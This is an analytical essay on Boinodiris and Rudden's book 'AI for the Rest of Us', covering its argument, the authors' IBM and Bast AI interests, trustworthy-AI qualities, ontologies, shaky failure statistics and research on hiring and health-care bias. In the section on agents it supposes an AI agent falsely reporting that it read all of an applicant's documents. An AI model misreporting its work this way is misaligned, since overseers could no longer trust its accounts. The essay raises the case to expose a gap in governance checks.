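# "AI for the Rest of Us" by Phaedra Boinodiris and Beth Rudden

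## The book, its authors and its readers

*AI for the Rest of Us* is a short book about artificial intelligence by Phaedra Boinodiris and Beth Rudden, two technologists with long careers at IBM. They wrote it for people outside the computing professions and published it independently in 2023. They discuss who makes AI systems, whose experience goes into them and who answers for the results, and argue that AI matters too much for technologists to settle those questions alone.

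Goodreads lists *AI for the Rest of Us* as a 153-page Kindle edition published on 19 May 2023. There is also a paperback. Some references give the year as 2022, which is probably a mistake. In *AI for the Rest of Us: two years later*, published in March 2025, Rudden and Boinodiris wrote that they had released the book two years before, which fits 2023 much better. Goodreads credits only Boinodiris, but she and Rudden both signed the 2025 article and refer in it to "our book".

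The title also causes confusion because several other books share it. One of them, reviewed by Publishers Weekly, is an introduction by Sairam Sundaresan, a machine learning researcher, who uses diagrams to explain how the algorithms work. The publisher's description of Boinodiris and Rudden's book doesn't mention algorithms.

### Two careers at IBM

Boinodiris came to AI through games. According to the Kenan Institute's profile *Phaedra Boinodiris*, she co-founded WomenGamers.Com, where she launched a scholarship programme for women studying game design, and helped to start IBM's first programme in "serious games", which are games for training and simulation. The institute is part of the University of North Carolina, where she took both her degrees. Her earlier book was *Serious Games for Business*. Since 2019 she has specialised in trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people have good reason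 to rely on. eSpeakers' profile *Phaedra Boinodiris* says she founded IBM Consulting's trustworthy AI practice that year, though KMWorld's *Connect with Phaedra Boinodiris* calls her a co-founder. She leads the practice and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Phaedra Boinodiris*, is working on a doctorate in AI and ethics at University College Dublin.

Rudden took a degree in classics and then a master's in anthropology, and Silicon Flatirons' profile *Beth Rudden* lists her later posts at IBM as chief data officer and chief data scientist. In an interview with the online magazine CanvasRebel, she said she had specialized in archaeology and came to see data much as an archaeologist sees a pot, as an artifact of human experience. The book starts with that phrase as its definition of data. She left IBM after some 20 years and launched her company, Bast AI, in October 2022,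 a month before the release of ChatGPT and about seven months before the book came out.

Both authors earn their living from the problem they describe. IBM sells software for AI governance, the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or buys. In June 2026, Ashoori and Byrd announced in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* that the research firm Gartner had placed IBM among the leaders of that market. Boinodiris's practice advises clients on AI governance. She also gives paid talks. The speakers' bureau Leading Authorities, on its page *Phaedra Boinodiris*, lists her fee as $10,000 to $20,000 near her home in North Carolina and $75,000 or more in Asia. The bureau's advertisement for one of her talks opens with the same four sentences as the publisher's description of the book.

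Rudden's company, Bast AI, sells "explainable" AI, which lets users find out why it produced a given answer. Customers install the program on their own machines, and it records which versions of which source and model were used for each answer. In their 2025 article, the authors present Bast AI's work at Maryville University as an example of educators as well as coders helping to build a system. They do not mention there that Rudden, according to Silicon Flatirons, sits on Maryville's board of trustees.

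This commercial interest is a reason to examine the book's remedies more closely than its diagnosis, because the remedies are what IBM and Bast AI sell. It does not make the argument wrong. Rudden's view of data goes back to her background in archaeology, and Boinodiris was working on inclusion in technology two decades before she had a consulting practice to promote.

### Four terms and a loan

The book's argument uses a few terms that a loan decision can explain. Suppose a bank wants a program to predict which applicants will repay. In older software, a programmer would write out the rules, such as refusing anyone who has missed three payments in the past year. A *model* here is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead. The bank supplies *training data*, in this case several thousand old loan files that record each applicant's income, job and debts and whether the loan was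 repaid. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

Now suppose this bank has seldom lent to people who earn in cash, such as market traders. Its files contain very few of them, so the model may rate financially sound traders as poor risks. If it does so regularly, the model has a *bias*, even if nobody at the bank intended it. A bias is a systematic error or slant, and this one puts a group of people at a disadvantage.

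Whether the trader gets her loan depends on more than the model's score. A manager chose to collect payslips and not bank deposits. A loan officer may or may not have the authority to overrule the score. If the trader is refused, she may learn why or may just get a form letter, and a better algorithm would not change that. A system is *sociotechnical* when its results depend on people and institutions as well as on the technology. In its description of the book, the publisher calls earning trust in AI a sociotechnical challenge and not a technical one, and most of the authors' recommendations follow from this.

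### The argument

With these terms in place, the book's central argument is the following:

1. People make data.
2. Models learn from data.
3. So a model represents only the people whose experience went into its data.
4. So people of every role and skill should take part in making models.

The publisher's description of *AI for the Rest of Us*, reproduced on AbeBooks, contains the first and last steps. The middle two are implicit in the stated aim that everyone's "story" should be part of the models. According to Trending in Education, a podcast on which Rudden discussed the book, she wrote it for similar reasons: representation matters, and AI needs broader adoption if it is to avoid the biases people have already seen in it.

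The first two steps are hard to dispute for the kind of AI the authors have in mind, but the third is too strong, because models generalise. If income and debt predict repayment among market traders just as they do among salaried clerks, a model trained without data about traders may still predict their repayment accurately. But the bank cannot know this without testing the model on traders, which requires data about them. This supports a weaker claim that is enough for the authors' purposes: when a group is missing from the data, nobody can be sure how the model treats that group.

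The fourth step needs more support, because people can be represented in the data without taking part in making the model. The bank could buy ten thousand files on market traders without speaking to any of them, and the traders' "story" would then be part of the model in the only sense that the first three steps require. Those steps are therefore not enough to show that the traders, or the loan officers, should help make the model.

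Boinodiris gave an answer in an early 2025 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, though the publisher's description does not show whether the book contains it. She said that most of the work of developing a model is choosing data, not writing code. Someone has to ask whether the data represent the people concerned, whether those people consented, and whether these are the right data for the problem. She pointed out that a computer science degree does not prepare anyone to answer such questions. In the bank's case, a loan officer who has dealt with traders for years will know not to ask them for payslips, but a programmer very likely will not.

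This repairs the argument but narrows its conclusion to including people who know something relevant about how a model will be used. The description calls for including everyone, "irrespective of your role and skillset". A loan officer has a strong claim to help with a lending model but no obvious claim to help with one that reads X-rays. Boinodiris and Rudden might accept this and reply that everybody is an expert in something. The slogan is sound on that reading, but each person then has a claim to help with only some models.

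### What the chapters cover

The book has 153 pages and at least twelve chapters, so the chapters average under thirteen pages each. Goodreads and AbeBooks don't give a table of contents, but Rudden and Boinodiris refer to four chapters by number in their 2025 article, and these references give a fair idea of the second half.

Chapter 5 is about opacity, which means that outsiders cannot tell how a company's AI works or what went into it. Boinodiris and Rudden treat this as a problem of power more than of engineering. Once the opacity ends, they write, "we can hold corporations responsible for their impact". In the bank example, a trader who cannot find out that the bank used a model to refuse her, or what data it used, does not know what to complain about or to whom.

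In chapter 10, Boinodiris and Rudden discuss ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a field and the relations between them that a program can consult. A lender's ontology might record that a mortgage is a kind of loan, that every loan has a borrower, and that a borrower's income may come from wages, trade or a pension. A program that uses an ontology can show which entries it relied on, whereas the numbers inside a trained model have no labels that a person could read. This is why they call ontologies the antidote to opacity in the 2025 article.

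Rudden's commercial interest is most apparent here, because her company, Bast AI, builds on ontologies. She told CanvasRebel that its method predicts far better than "black box" models, whose workings nobody can inspect, but she offered no test results in support. Ontologies are also written by people, who can leave things out, and Boinodiris and Rudden should be the first to see that difficulty. If the people who write the lender's ontology forget that income can come from trade, the market trader will be left out again. However, someone can read the ontology and notice the gap.

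Chapter 11 sets out roles and responsibilities for responsible AI. Chapter 12 describes the organisational culture that Boinodiris and Rudden think responsible AI needs: a "growth mindset" (roughly, the belief that people can improve through effort), teams from several disciplines, and diverse leadership. Boinodiris's consulting work covers these subjects. In 2025, she and Rudden complained that many organisations had still not created the posts that chapter 11 describes.

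Boinodiris and Rudden also recall arguing in the book that meaningful AI needs neither massive datasets nor supercomputers, and they count DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained models caused a stir in early 2025, as confirmation. DeepSeek is an odd example, because it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) with about two thousand specialised chips. This showed that a strong general model could cost less than most people had supposed, but not that one could be built without massive data. The claim is more plausible for narrow tools like those Bast AI makes, such as a program that answers questions from one university's own documents.

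According to the publisher's description, the earlier chapters include a conceptual model for data, a comparison of what humans and machines do well, and a list of qualities, from accountability to data privacy, that the authors think nobody teaches or insists on. Rod Naquin, a Goodreads reviewer, writes that the book is full of QR codes, which serve as its references.

### Who the book is for

Boinodiris and Rudden intend the book for everyone, and its description includes the line "Ergo, this book is for you!" In the 2025 article, they name firefighters, nurses and teachers among the people whose voices AI needs. Readers who finish the book should be able to describe the power structures around AI, understand how roles in the field are changing, argue for the culture that responsible AI requires, and know what it means to be a good "parent" to AI. The authors do not promise to teach them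 technical skills.

"AI for the Rest of Us" offers different things to two kinds of reader. The first is a member of the public on whom other people use AI, like the trader who wants a loan. The second works inside an organisation that builds or buys AI, like the loan officer. In Chapter 5, Boinodiris and Rudden demand that corporations answer for what they deploy, which is relevant to the trader. Chapters 11 and 12 are more useful to the loan officer, who can at least ask her employer who is in charge of the model, while the trader can do little to change a bank's culture from outside. The talk that Boinodiris gives under the book's title is for the second group, since eSpeakers advertises it as perfect for "all employees".

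The description doesn't explain the word "parent". The authors come closest in 2025, when they compare feeding unrefined data to GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, with expecting a toddler to learn physics from Wikipedia. They seem to mean that a model, like a small child, picks up whatever its surroundings contain, so those who raise it must choose the surroundings carefully and take responsibility for what it does. The comparison works up to a point, but a child usually has one or two parents whom everybody can identify, while the bank's model has a supplier, a data team, a lending department and a board. Each can easily believe that one of the others is looking after it. Rudden and Boinodiris blame many failed AI projects on this sort of mismatch, in which the people responsible for a system lack the authority to change it, and give the example of an intern in charge of a million-dollar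 system.

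## What the authors ask of a trustworthy AI system

According to its publisher, *AI for the Rest of Us* explains why seven qualities are essential in AI: accountability, fairness, transparency, explainability, kindness, robustness and data privacy. IBM calls five of these, all except accountability and kindness, the pillars of trustworthy AI.

In an IBM video, *Five Pillars of Trustworthy AI*, Boinodiris turns each pillar into a question that an organisation should be able to answer about its model. The table applies her questions to the bank from the loan example. The video doesn't cover the last two qualities, so the questions for those two come from her comments on the podcast *Pondering AI*.

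| Quality | Question for the bank | IBM pillar? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Is the model fair to everybody, especially groups that have lost out in the past? | Yes |
| Explainability | Can the bank tell an applicant what data and methods went into the model, and where the data came from? | Yes |
| Robustness | Can anybody hack the model to favour one applicant or harm another? | Yes |
| Transparency | Does the bank tell applicants at the start that it uses a model, and offer them a fact sheet about it? | Yes |
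| Data privacy | Does the bank protect applicants' data? | Yes |
| Accountability | Who answers for the model's output? | No |
| Kindness | What would applicants want to see in a kind model? | No |

Boinodiris's explainability question is about how the model was made. The bank could answer it in full, and the market trader could read the whole history of its loan files without learning why it refused her. IBM's own definition of explainability is stricter, since it requires a system to explain how and why it reached a particular conclusion. Boinodiris came closer to this on the podcast Smart Talks with IBM, where she asked whether a person can find out what data about her went into a decision.

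The qualities can also conflict. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and law at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that everybody favours fairness but people mean very different things by it, and that organisations will have to trade transparency against privacy or explainability against accuracy. For instance, to check whether its model is fair to an ethnic minority, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to it, but asking them may intrude on their privacy. The researcher Kush Varshney writes in IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* that each pillar also has more than one measure, and that the measures have different consequences for policy.

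Accountability helps here, because somebody has to make these choices and defend them. But a bank could meet all five of IBM's standards and still refuse the trader in one curt line, with no hint of what she might do differently. Of the qualities on the list, only kindness rules this out. It is also by far the vaguest, which makes it a good test of the method Boinodiris uses to turn values into instructions for engineers.

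### How to build a kind exam

Boinodiris described the method on Pondering AI. She brings together people from different disciplines, including domain experts, who know the field where the system will work and need not know computing. They first check that the planned use of AI serves the organisation's mission, and then work through four steps:

1. They list the system's main purpose, the other good it might do, and the harm it might do without anyone intending it.
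2. Given those harms, they choose the values that the system should reflect.
3. For each value, they write down what developers must build into the model.
4. They write down what the people and systems around the model must do.

She calls the results of the last two steps functional and non-functional requirements. Engineers normally use "non-functional" for qualities such as speed and reliability, so her usage is broader than theirs.

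Boinodiris gives the example of a Californian client that wanted to use AI to make school tests fairer to pupils who are neurodivergent, come from another culture or speak English as a second language. The client listed kindness among its values, and the group then had to work out what to tell an engineer to build. Boinodiris didn't name the client, but it was almost certainly Smarter Balanced, a consortium that supplies tests to American states. UC Santa Cruz (2024) announced that she would advise a panel on the consortium's project with IBM Consulting. The project led to Smarter Balanced's *Student-Centric Design Principles for Responsible Use of AI* (2025).

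The participants imagined a program that would assess sixth-graders, aged eleven or twelve, by conversing with them in speech and text during a formal English test. They foresaw harms including damage to pupils' mental health, difficulties for those still learning English, and security breaches. They settled on eight principles, most adapted from IBM's pillars. Under "kind", they asked for directions and feedback that put humanity, caring and motivation first. Their example is a system that gives a pupil her results directly, tells her how to improve and redirects her when she makes a mistake.

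An engineer could build that, so the method does turn a vague word into a feature. The fourth step is less detailed. Smarter Balanced gives no example of what a school must do to make the test kind, though an obvious one would be having a teacher at hand when a result upsets a child. It also offers no way to measure kindness, so a buyer can't tell a kind program from one whose vendor calls it kind.

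The example also has a problem, because redirecting a pupil after a mistake in a formal test changes what her score means. A pupil who needed help may end up with the same mark as one who didn't. The participants voted on minimum requirements for the system, but a vote can only show what the group prefers. Finding out whether the scores still meant anything would require trying the program on pupils, and the document describes no such trial. When Smarter Balanced (2025) released the principles, Boinodiris called them "a thoughtful starting point", which seems about right.

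Her account of the case is also tidier than the consortium's. She describes a method that starts with the harms and uses them to suggest the values. At Smarter Balanced, participants drew up the values and requirements before they turned to the harms, although they went over the material several times. Boinodiris also said that the client's think tank came up with kindness, but kindness was already on the list in her book, which came out in 2023, before the project began. Smarter Balanced compared its principles with those of five other organisations and found kindness in none of them, so a coincidence is not very likely. Boinodiris may well have brought the value with her. That would be a pity, because the method's appeal is that the values are supposed to come from the client and the people affected.

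### A person with a budget

Boinodiris holds that accountability starts with a named person. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* likewise emphasizes that the job needs power and a funded mandate, and "can't just be a side gig". The person need not be a technologist. Boinodiris said on Smart Talks with IBM that 80% of the people leading such work were now business leaders in non-technical roles, such as chief compliance or legal officers, whereas three years earlier technical leaders had led it.

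This person must first get the organisation to agree on the values its models should reflect. She must then list every model it has built or bought. This is hard partly because, as Boinodiris told Techstrong AI, many organisations assume they use no AI when their ordinary business software contains it. The inventory also depends on forms that other employees fill in, and IBM acknowledges in its guidance that many of them have no incentive to do so thoughtfully. For example, a lending manager who wants her new model approved is unlikely to describe its risks in detail.

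Rudden and Boinodiris also ask for audits, which check whether a model behaves as the organisation requires. They want these to cover bought models too, and advise buyers to put spot checks into their contracts and make vendors prove that their AI meets the buyer's standards. This is good advice for a large bank, but a small credit union that buys from one of a few big suppliers will probably have to accept the contract it is offered.

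The accountable person must also look beyond the law, because an AI system can be "lawful but awful". Rudden and Boinodiris's example, biased hiring tools, is not the best one, since American law can forbid a hiring test that disproportionately screens out one group even if the employer meant no harm (this is called disparate impact). A better example might be a lending model that finds the customers least likely to shop around and charges them more. That would be legal in many places, so a compliance officer who checked only for violations of regulations would approve it.

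These measures make someone inside the bank answerable to the bank. Boinodiris adds that organisations should protect whistleblowers and collect complaints from users, which would help. But the accountable person still works for the company whose models she judges, and the trader has no power over her or the company.

In 2025, Rudden and Boinodiris warned that agents would make governance more urgent. An agent is an AI system that can act as well as answer questions. It can choose its own steps, consult databases or adjust a factory machine. Boinodiris pointed out on Pondering AI that one agent may take its input from another model, with fewer people to notice a mistake. At the bank, one agent might read the trader's documents, a second score her application and a third send the refusal. If the first misreads her deposits, the other two will pass the error along, and no loan officer will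 see it before the letter goes out.

Rudden has since proposed a remedy in an interview with Rasmus (2026), *Beth Rudden, CEO & Chair of Bast.ai, on Ontology-Driven, Agentic AI*. She recommended giving each agent one small task, controlling its inputs and outputs, and recording every step. She calls instructions such as "don't lie" wishes rather than controls. Limiting what an agent can see and do is surely the sounder approach, but it also limits the agent's ability to work out for itself how to do a job, which is part of what attracts buyers.

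Agents also reveal a gap in the list of seven qualities. None of them, as Boinodiris defines them, deals with a model that misleads the people checking it. The bank's first agent might report that it had read all the trader's documents when it had skipped half of them. Boinodiris's questions about robustness concern tampering by outsiders. IBM's definition adds abnormal inputs, and Varshney's adds upheavals such as a pandemic, but all these problems start outside the model. Explainability comes closest to covering the gap, but an explanation is of little use if the model can shape it to suit the reader. An accountable person could add a check for misleading reports to her audits, but she would have to compare the model's work with other records rather than rely on the model's own account.

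### Where the 85% comes from

Boinodiris also makes a commercial argument that most AI projects fail without this work. On Pondering AI, she put the share at 85% and said these projects failed because they had no link to the organisation's strategy, the staff lacked the skills, or people didn't trust the model. In the IBM video, she said that over 80% of proofs of concept stall in testing, usually for lack of trust. On Smart Talks with IBM, she said that about 80% of investments "get stuck", and credited IBM research without naming a study. These claims differ, since a stalled project may recover and one that reaches customers may still fail.

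The 85% figure most likely comes from a press release in which Gartner (2018) predicted that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. This was a forecast of errors, not a count of failures. Gartner would have had few projects to count, because only 4% of the chief information officers in its survey had put AI to use. IBM's *Is your data AI-ready?* repeats the forecast accurately.

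In June 2019, Pactera (2019), a technology company that sells AI services, announced that 85% of AI projects "ultimately fail", but its press release doesn't explain where the number came from. DeNisco Rayome (2019) repeated it in TechRepublic the same day, in *Why 85% of AI projects fail*. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces the popular version of the claim to a misreading of Gartner.

The 80% figure resembles the result of a 2019 survey for Alegion, a company that prepares training data, although Boinodiris doesn't cite it. Nearly eight in ten of the surveyed organisations working on AI reported that projects had stalled. The survey had 227 participants and counted organisations rather than projects, so a firm with one stalled project out of ten counted as much as a firm with all ten stalled. It also gives little support to the idea that distrust is the main reason projects stall. According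 to OODA Loop, Alegion's chief executive named the volume and quality of training data as the biggest obstacle, though his company has a commercial interest in that explanation.

Better-known research doesn't support the number. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, the research institute RAND took its 80% from other people's work and itself interviewed 65 experts about why projects fail. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) examined a 95% failure rate for pilot projects. That figure comes from an MIT project that looked at 300 AI projects, interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees, and it appeared after Boinodiris made her claim. Fortune noted that the MIT project promotes its own agent technology and so might gain from bad news about current methods.

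Many AI projects do stall, and distrust is a believable reason in some cases. But nobody in this chain of sources measured an 85% failure rate. Gartner's original sentence, which is about bias, would have supported the book's argument better than Boinodiris's version.

### Maps against opacity

The authors' main technical remedy is the ontology, the formal map of concepts described earlier. Charley Johnson, who writes the newsletter Untangled, recounts Rudden's best example from a conversation with her. A caregiver asks why her husband is "acting weird" after his accident, but the term in his clinical record is "behavioral dysregulation". She will not find the answer by searching for her own phrase, and a system that only matches patterns of words has no principled way to relate the two descriptions.

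A clinician can use an ontology to record that "acting weird" is an everyday phrase for several possible conditions, that behavioural dysregulation is one of them, and that it can follow a head injury. Each entry can point to a document. The program can then match the caregiver's own words to the hospital's guidance and show her which passage it used. If it gives a wrong answer, a nurse can find and correct the link that caused the error.

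Someone has to draw the map, however, and Johnson points out that executives and frontline workers have different maps of the same organisation, so formalising one is a political choice. In the medical example, a doctor might see the husband's behaviour as a symptom, while his wife might see it as a change in the man she married and an insurer might see it as a condition it doesn't cover. Johnson still prefers a deliberate choice to none, and suggests comparing the views of people in different positions.

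In the interview with Rasmus, Rudden answers that an organisation needs a library of maps. A clinical team and a billing team can each have their own, and people can look at the same material with patient safety or cost in mind. This deals with rivalry between departments that can pay for a map. It helps the caregiver less, because she is an individual rather than a department, and someone must still decide which map the program uses when she types her question.

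An ontology also doesn't clarify what happens inside a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. Rudden accepts this up to a point, since her aim is to control what surrounds the model. She describes an auditor who has to explain why an AI rejected a vendor's application but has only a confidence score and a chart of influential factors. The auditor calls this "a description of an answer". Rudden wants her to be able to trace the answer to a particular source document.

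Whether that is enough depends on what the model does with the document. If the program quotes a passage word for word, the auditor can read the passage and judge for herself. If a neural network reads the passage and then rejects the vendor, the record will show the input and output but not how the network got from one to the other, which is what the vendor's lawyer is asking about. "Antidote to opacity" is therefore too strong a description of ontologies. They make a system's sources visible, which may be most of what users need from a program that answers questions from a hospital's own leaflets.

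As evidence that the approach works, Rudden describes a nursing programme that was losing half the students in two courses. Her team spent months finding out why and concluded that the syllabus was organised by week and the textbook by topic, while students needed to revise by exam. They built an ontology that linked topics to weeks and weeks to exams, so a student who asked for practice questions for the third exam got only the relevant material. Rudden reports that dropout fell by 30% and that the programme avoided $3.2 million in costs. She mentions no comparison group, and the months of research into the students' difficulties might have helped even if the team had used different software or just written a better syllabus on paper.

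### DeepSeek and the need for data

*AI for the Rest of Us* claims that AI doesn't need massive datasets or supercomputers, and this is plainly true of some AI. The bank's loan model learns from several thousand files, and an ordinary computer could train it. But this was true long before DeepSeek, whose V3 is a very different kind of model.

V3's training data are equal in length to about 150 million novels, at roughly 100,000 tokens per novel. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.8 million hours on specialised chips. A single chip would have needed more than 300 years, so the job required what would ordinarily be called a supercomputer.

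Boinodiris and Rudden's claim that cleverer methods can beat sheer size is better supported. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance over time. But they do this by getting more out of each chip, and the leading companies have used them to build stronger models rather than to do without the chips.

Rudden told Rasmus that an explicit ontology can cut computing by 70%, because the program sends the model less text with each question. That reduction applies to using a model, which someone must first train. In her scheme, organisations own their ontologies and rent the model, which they can swap for another supplier's. A hospital can do useful work with a small, well-ordered collection of its own documents, but only because another company has already trained a large model on an enormous amount of text. Even if the hospital's nurses have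 checked every entry in the ontology, they will have had no say in what went into that text.

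## How bias enters data and models

In Boinodiris and Rudden's account, bias begins with data, so the text used to train a rented model matters. Suppose a firm wants a model to choose which job applicants to interview, and has ten years of personnel files to train it on. If data are an artifact of human experience, the firm should question its files as an archaeologist would question a pot, asking who made them, what for, and why they survived when others did not. Managers wrote the performance ratings to set bonuses, not to train a model, and relied on their own ideas of what a good employee looks like. The files also cover only people the firm hired, so they don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done.

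A model trained to match these files cannot separate a fact about an employee from her manager's opinion of her. If managers marked women down, the model that best predicts the ratings will mark them down too. Boinodiris told Pondering AI that models act "like a mirror that reflects our biases back towards us". This is the most persuasive part of the authors' account because it explains how careful engineers can build a discriminatory system.

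Training data can also leave people out. On the Infosys Knowledge Institute's podcast *AI Interrogator* (2024), Boinodiris recalled a girl from Nepal who asked an image generator to paint two children in her mountain village. It painted the mountains beautifully but gave the children blond hair and blue eyes. Boinodiris used the picture to start a conversation about the training data, which presumably included many more blond, blue-eyed children than children from Nepal.

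### 180 biases and 70% of the work

Boinodiris often says that people have over 180 biases, or "over 188 biases and counting" in the Infosys interview. IBM's *Tackling bias in AI* also puts the number above 180, shortly after defining unconscious bias as unsupported judgement for or against people, things or groups, so a reader could easily conclude that psychologists have found 180 kinds of prejudice.

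The figure of 180 biases counts cognitive biases, or regular errors in thinking. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) attributes it to six decades of research on human judgement. The *Cognitive Bias Codex* by jm3, a data file that sorts "180+" of these biases, includes the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Such errors can feed prejudice. A loan officer who vividly remembers one market trader's default may overrate the risk of lending to all traders. But many of the 180 have nothing to do with groups of people, and the length of the list doesn't show how much any of them affects a dataset.

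She also says that well over 70% of the work goes into choosing data. She gives no source, but the figure resembles a popular claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time preparing data. In *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data?*, the blogger ldodds (2020) traced that claim from an IBM marketing page through a business magazine and another IBM page to a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sells data preparation. Guess, who summarised the survey for the trade site Dataversity, reports that it covered about 80 data scientists, who spent 60% of their time cleaning and organising data and 19% collecting it.

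Later surveys found that data preparation took a smaller share of working time. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science*, with 3,493 respondents, put preparation and cleansing at about 38%, and a 2018 survey that ldodds cites gave 11% for gathering data and 15% for cleaning it. None of these surveys measured time spent choosing data, and someone can spend months correcting dates and removing duplicates without asking who is missing from the data.

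Boinodiris could drop the number without weakening her argument much. She wants to persuade people that the important decisions about a model are not about code, and hours are a poor measure of importance. A team may spend a single afternoon choosing what its model will predict, and that choice can do more harm than anything the team does over the following year.

### What to ask about a dataset

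Boinodiris raises questions about representation, consent and whether domain experts think the data fit the problem. In a 2022 talk reported by KMWorld, she also wanted people to ask who or what produced the data, who is responsible for managing them, and whether they reveal judgements against a group.

The table lists all these questions alongside the main ways bias can affect a hiring decision. A *label* is the answer a model learns to match for each example, such as an employee's rating. The *target* is the quantity the firm has decided to predict. A *proxy* is a piece of information that reveals another.

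| Route | Example at the hiring firm | Do her questions cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Past discrimination | Managers promoted few women, and the files record this | Yes |
| Missing people | The files contain hardly anyone over 50 | Yes |
| Labels | Managers rated the same work lower when a woman did it | Yes, if somebody asks who wrote the ratings |
| Proxies | Career breaks hint at an applicant's gender | No |
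| Target | The firm predicts who will stay longest and calls that merit | Only through the question for domain experts |
| Later training | The model's supplier changes its preferences after the main training | No |
| Use of the output | Recruiters accept the model's ranking without reading the CVs | No |

Boinodiris addresses the last of these elsewhere, warning that people may assume a model's output must be correct. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment that supports her concern. In it, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with help from simulated models that preferred applicants of one race. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the model's advice up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who can overrule the model may therefore protect applicants much less than the firm supposes.

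### Fifty men and thirty women

Boinodiris complains that technologists build models without understanding disparate impact. The basic calculation compares the rates at which two groups are selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and its model selects 50 men and 30 women. The selection rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.6. Under a long-standing US guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a sign of disparate impact. With 50 men selected, the firm would need to select at least 40 women to reach that threshold.

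The ratio can indicate unlawful discrimination but does not prove it. If the model had selected five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the difference. An employer can also defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, planned to rescind the guideline in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The ban on unjustified disparate impact in hiring would remain even without the guideline's measure of it, because Congress wrote the ban into statute.

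In their 2025 article, Rudden and Boinodiris called for "AI janitors" to clean biased data. Deleting the gender column, the obvious first job for a janitor at this firm, may not change the result at all. Suppose past managers disliked career gaps, so the model, now without gender data, selects 60% of applicants with unbroken careers and 10% of those with a gap. Of the 100 men, 80 have unbroken careers and 20 have a gap, so the model selects 48 and 2 of them, or 50 in total. Of the 100 women, 40 have unbroken careers and 60 have a gap, so it selects 24 and 6, or 30 in total.

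The ratio is still 0.6, although the model treats a man and a woman with the same career identically. Whether the firm can justify this depends on whether a gap predicts worse work or only what past managers disliked. The janitor could delete the gaps as well, but other traces of gender would remain. *Linguistic Triggers* also cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues showing that the numbers models use to represent short professional biographies contain information about gender. Without the gender column, the firm could no longer calculate the ratio.

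### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is a commercial program that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' medical records.

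The software did not use race, and the sample included Black patients (about 12%). But at the score above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The bias arose because the program predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is true in general, but Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program predicted cost quite accurately for both groups. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict a combination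 of cost and health, they reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

Most of Boinodiris's questions would not have revealed this problem, because the data were inclusive and probably well managed. Her question about whether domain experts think the data fit the problem might have, since a nurse could well have objected that a patient who costs little is not always healthy. But hospitals had used the program without their nurses and doctors noticing. Domain experts can't help much unless they know what a model predicts and can see its results for each group.

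### Bias that later training adds

Companies build language models in two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to continue an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, the company adjusts the model with examples of good answers and with feedback to make it a useful assistant. If the model only reproduced the patterns in its pre-training text, its hiring decisions should resemble those of human employers, who on average still favour applicants with White-sounding names.

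In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for hiring bias. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name, and asked whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended calling applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a somewhat larger gap than a big field experiment had found among American employers. It also favoured men. The 13 later models showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3 points, and most of those tested for gender favoured women. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no racial or gender gap.

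Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the reversal, but they tested only finished models, and only one was from before 2024. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's assessments of applicants reproduced the gendered language of the job advertisements.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested the effect of post-training by comparing ten models, including IBM's Granite 4, with their versions from before post-training. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models.

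Post-training also made the models agree with one another more. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. An applicant rejected because of one employer's prejudices can try another employer with different ones, but is less likely to succeed if both use models with the same preferences. The ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently, but companies already face legal risk. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software to most of the largest American companies, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

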